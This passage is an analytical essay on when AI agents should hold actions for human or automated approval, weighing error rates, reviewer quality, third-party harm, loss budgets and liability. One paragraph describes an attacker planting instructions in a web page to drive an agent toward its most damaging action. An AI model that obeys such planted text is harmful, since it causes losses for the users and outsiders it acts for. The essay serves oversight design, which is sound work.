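The effect of interrupting someone is easy to misjudge. If she is free, a prompt disturbs her little, but each one also makes her less attentive to the next. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines the trade-off between searching for a missing fact and asking a person. In its example, the agent should ask at once if the cost of submitting a question is at most 1.5 units, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

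A check can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster when the agents asked for confirmation at points a model had chosen during the task than when the agents asked only at the end, and 81% preferred the mid-task checks. An early check prevents the agent from building more steps on a mistake. In such cases c may be close to zero or negative, and a hold is worthwhile even for fairly minor actions.

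### When approval is automatic

If the user approves everything, q is zero and the rule never recommends a hold, even for the confidential email. This is correct, since a prompt that nobody reads only wastes time. But it doesn't justify removing the prompt and letting the agent send the file. The expected loss from the email is still $250, so the firm has to find a better check or bar the agent from sending it.

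The quality of the check is therefore a design choice. In the Anthropic trial, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated reviewer caught 89%. At those rates instead of 50%, the email hold would save $34 with a human reviewer and about $223 with the automated one. Both are well above $1, so even an inattentive reviewer is better than none for this email. But the automated reviewer would save nearly $190 more per email, which would pay for a lot of computing.

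Those rates come from coding commands. A reviewer that detects destructive commands may still miss that a contract belongs to the wrong client, so a firm needs a separate q for each kind of mistake it worries about.

### Losses that fall on other people

The person who chooses the holds often doesn't bear the loss. Suppose an agent emails 300 customers the wrong address for an event. The firm spends $100 on apologies, and each customer wastes $20 on travel. With a 0.5% chance of error and nothing recoverable, a hold saves the firm an expected $0.25, so the firm would send the message immediately. Counting the customers' $6,000 raises the saving to $15.25, so the firm should hold the message.

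A judge using Posner's formula can count harm to outsiders on whichever side it belongs. But Bray warns that judges tend to overlook this harm because the parties write all the arguments. A developer who sets L by asking users how much mistakes harm them introduces the same bias. In the PocketOS case, much of Saturday's disruption fell on the rental firms and their customers, who had no say over the agent's permissions.

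*AURA-Eval* (2026) divides severity into four parts, which makes outsiders harder to overlook. The first is the intensity of the harm, such as whether a message contains a scheduling error or leaked passwords. The second is scale, meaning how many people or systems the action directly affects. The other two are how vulnerable those affected are and how many other things depend on what the agent changed. Sending the same leaked password to a thousand people instead of one greatly increases the scale but leaves the intensity unchanged.

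Holds can also hurt outsiders, such as a supplier that needs a $20,000 payment to pay its staff, so c should include the harm a delay does to them.

### Many small acts

A risk that is negligible once may be large after a hundred repetitions. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) uses the standard formula for independent risks, in which the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

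R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100 transfers that each have a 1% chance of error, R is 63%.

This alone doesn't refute the holding rule. If an agent sends 1,000 routine emails and a hold would save $0.25 on each, holding them all still costs $1,000 to save $250. But it does change the best thing to check. If the agent writes all 1,000 from one template, a person can review the template and the recipient list for a few dollars and catch many of the same mistakes.

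The rule fails when the mistakes have a common cause and the firm can't afford them all at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulates fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The firm will risk at most $250,000 of unrecoverable loss a day. A sudden rise in a supplier's price gives every agent a reason to buy at the same moment. Each order passes its own check, yet the firm's exposure averages 2.4 times its limit. With a thousand agents and the same limit, exposure reaches 48 times the limit.

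Mohammadi proposes that all the agents share a running total of unrecoverable loss. Before each purchase, trusted software estimates how much of the money the firm couldn't get back and adds it to the total. The software refuses the purchase if the total would exceed the limit, and it charges any action it doesn't recognize at the most expensive matching rate. The firm stayed within its limit in all 300 simulated runs. But the software allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and the firm would presumably have wanted some of those it refused. A circuit breaker that stopped the agents after observed losses reached the limit was less effective when its information was delayed. Exposure reached 2.2 times the limit because the purchases had already gone through.

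The account depends on accurate estimates. Mohammadi finds that losses can still exceed the limit if someone misclassifies the purchases or the software treats connected losses as independent.

Limiting each task's total risk may do more harm than good. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 actions and gave every method the same computing budget for checks. Adding a limit on each task's total risk raised the share of tasks with a serious failure from 7.0% to 11.8%. Once a task had reached its limit, even trivial actions near the end were checked, which left less computing for checks on dangerous ones. A running total probably works better for money, where the firm has one real limit across all its agents, than for the steps of a single task.

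### When the delay does the damage

A cost of $1 is reasonable only if waiting is merely a nuisance. Suppose the $20,000 transfer is a deposit on a house, due at five o'clock. If holding it overnight creates a 5% chance of losing the house, which would cost the buyer $10,000, the hold adds $500 to c, and the $80 saving no longer justifies it. She could still have someone call the seller's lawyer before five to confirm the account number.

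Hospitals have tested holds where the stakes are higher. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies of software that warns doctors about prescriptions, and almost all report better prescribing. One alert came close to blocking doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, a potentially dangerous combination. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, which the reviewers consider clinically important.

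In the stapler case, the manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months after the judge issued the injunction. Posner doubted that the order had caused this but accepted that the risk of bankrupting a defendant counts against an injunction. Environmental economists face the same problem with climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but irreversible warming continues in the meantime.

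A hold should therefore have a time limit and a way for someone to release it early. Bray recommends that courts issue more fixed-period injunctions and name in advance the information that would lead them to extend or end one. An agent's developer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. A transfer to an unknown payee should lapse, because the user can send it later. If an agent has detected a break-in and is trying to lock an account, the lock should go ahead, because a wrongly locked account is usually easy to unlock.

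### When nobody knows the error rate

Swygert's complaint applies to agents as well, because a firm that has just installed one has little idea how often it makes mistakes. It can avoid part of the problem by turning the rule around and asking how high the error rate would have to be to justify a hold. That threshold is c divided by q × L × (1 − u). With the same assumptions as before:

| Action | Check it if the agent errs more often than |
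|---|---|
| Editing a private file | 1 time in 5 |
| Buying the ticket, while the buyer can still cancel | 1 time in 10 |
| The ticket, just before the cancellation period ends | 1 time in 180 |
| Transferring $20,000 to a new payee | 1 time in 8,000 |
| Emailing the confidential attachment | 1 time in 25,000 |

A rough error rate is enough to show that the email should wait, because a firm would need a record of many thousands of flawless emails to justify sending one unchecked. The file edit doesn't need a hold unless the agent's error rate is remarkably high. Only the late check on the ticket is close enough to the threshold for the estimate to matter much, and a wrong decision there costs a few dollars.

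This fits Laycock's view that judges should compare harms broadly, as severe or slight and fixable or not. Such broad comparisons work less well for many ordinary actions near the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues halved their software's estimates of the chance of error, the share of tasks with a serious failure rose from 7.0% to 16.6%. Halving its estimates of the harm raised the share to 18.8%. When unsure, a firm should assume a high error rate, because a needless hold usually does far less harm than a missed mistake.

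An agent's average error rate can also be misleading. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page tries to cause the most damaging action available, so an agent that normally makes an error once in a thousand actions may be almost certain to make one when it reads that page. After an agent has read material from strangers, its past record is poor evidence of whether its next payment will be correct.

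### Severity or liability instead

Many developers would prefer a rule with no multiplication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person whenever the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit.

Such a rule is easy to audit and needs no estimate of how good the reviewer is. An agent that is confidently wrong can't bypass the second and third conditions. The rule's weakness is that it requires many approvals. The guide lists sending emails as irreversible, so even a routine delivery notice would need approval. If a mistake in that notice costs $20, the check is worth five cents under the holding rule.

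Zhang and colleagues compared the triggers directly. Every method that used checks used the same amount of computing for them, but the methods differed in how they selected the actions to check.

| Which actions get the strongest checks | Tasks with a serious failure | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Those most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
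| Those that would do the most harm | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Those with the highest product of the two | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Severity is clearly a better trigger than the agent's uncertainty, and almost as good as the two combined. Severity alone does best of the three on serious failures, although that measure counts only mistakes with severe consequences. Multiplying severity by the chance of error reduced total harm by a further 12% and sent slightly fewer actions to a person. A firm with no usable estimate of the error rate loses fairly little by using severity alone.

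These results depend on the simulation's optimistic assumption that human approval prevents 96% of mistakes, far more than the testers in Anthropic's trial caught. With realistic reviewers, sending more actions to people would prevent far fewer mistakes, and the severity trigger's results would worsen most.

Severity also needs to mean the loss that remains after recovery, because a plain spending limit treats a returnable purchase like a final one.

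The other alternative is to delay no actions and make someone pay for mistakes afterwards. Correct actions then go ahead immediately, and if the agent's provider has to pay, the cost falls on the company that knows most about the agent's error rate. Courts sometimes accept a version of this. Bray describes cases in which the defendant avoids an injunction by posting a bond that would cover the claimant's losses. A satisfactory bond can eliminate the irreparable harm, and therefore the reason for the injunction.

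A provider's guarantee would work the same way for an agent's user. If the provider promised to refund 90% of whatever she couldn't recover from a mistaken transfer, u would rise from 0.2 to 0.92, and a hold would be worth $8 to her instead of $80. But the provider would bear the rest of the loss, so it would want a hold for the same reason she did.

Liability works badly where the loss exceeds what the responsible party can pay, where the victim never learns what happened, or where money is a poor substitute for what was lost. The distributor needed its injunction because a judgment against an insolvent manufacturer would have been worth little. A judgment against a small company whose agent leaks 10,000 medical records would also be worth little, and some of the patients may never learn where the leak came from.

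For losses that someone can measure and pay, liability and holds can support each other. Posner called the injunction formula a counterpart to Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence, under which a shipowner is liable for failing to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. A hold is also a precaution, so if courts applied Hand's test to agents, a firm that skipped a $1 check with an expected saving of $80 would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.
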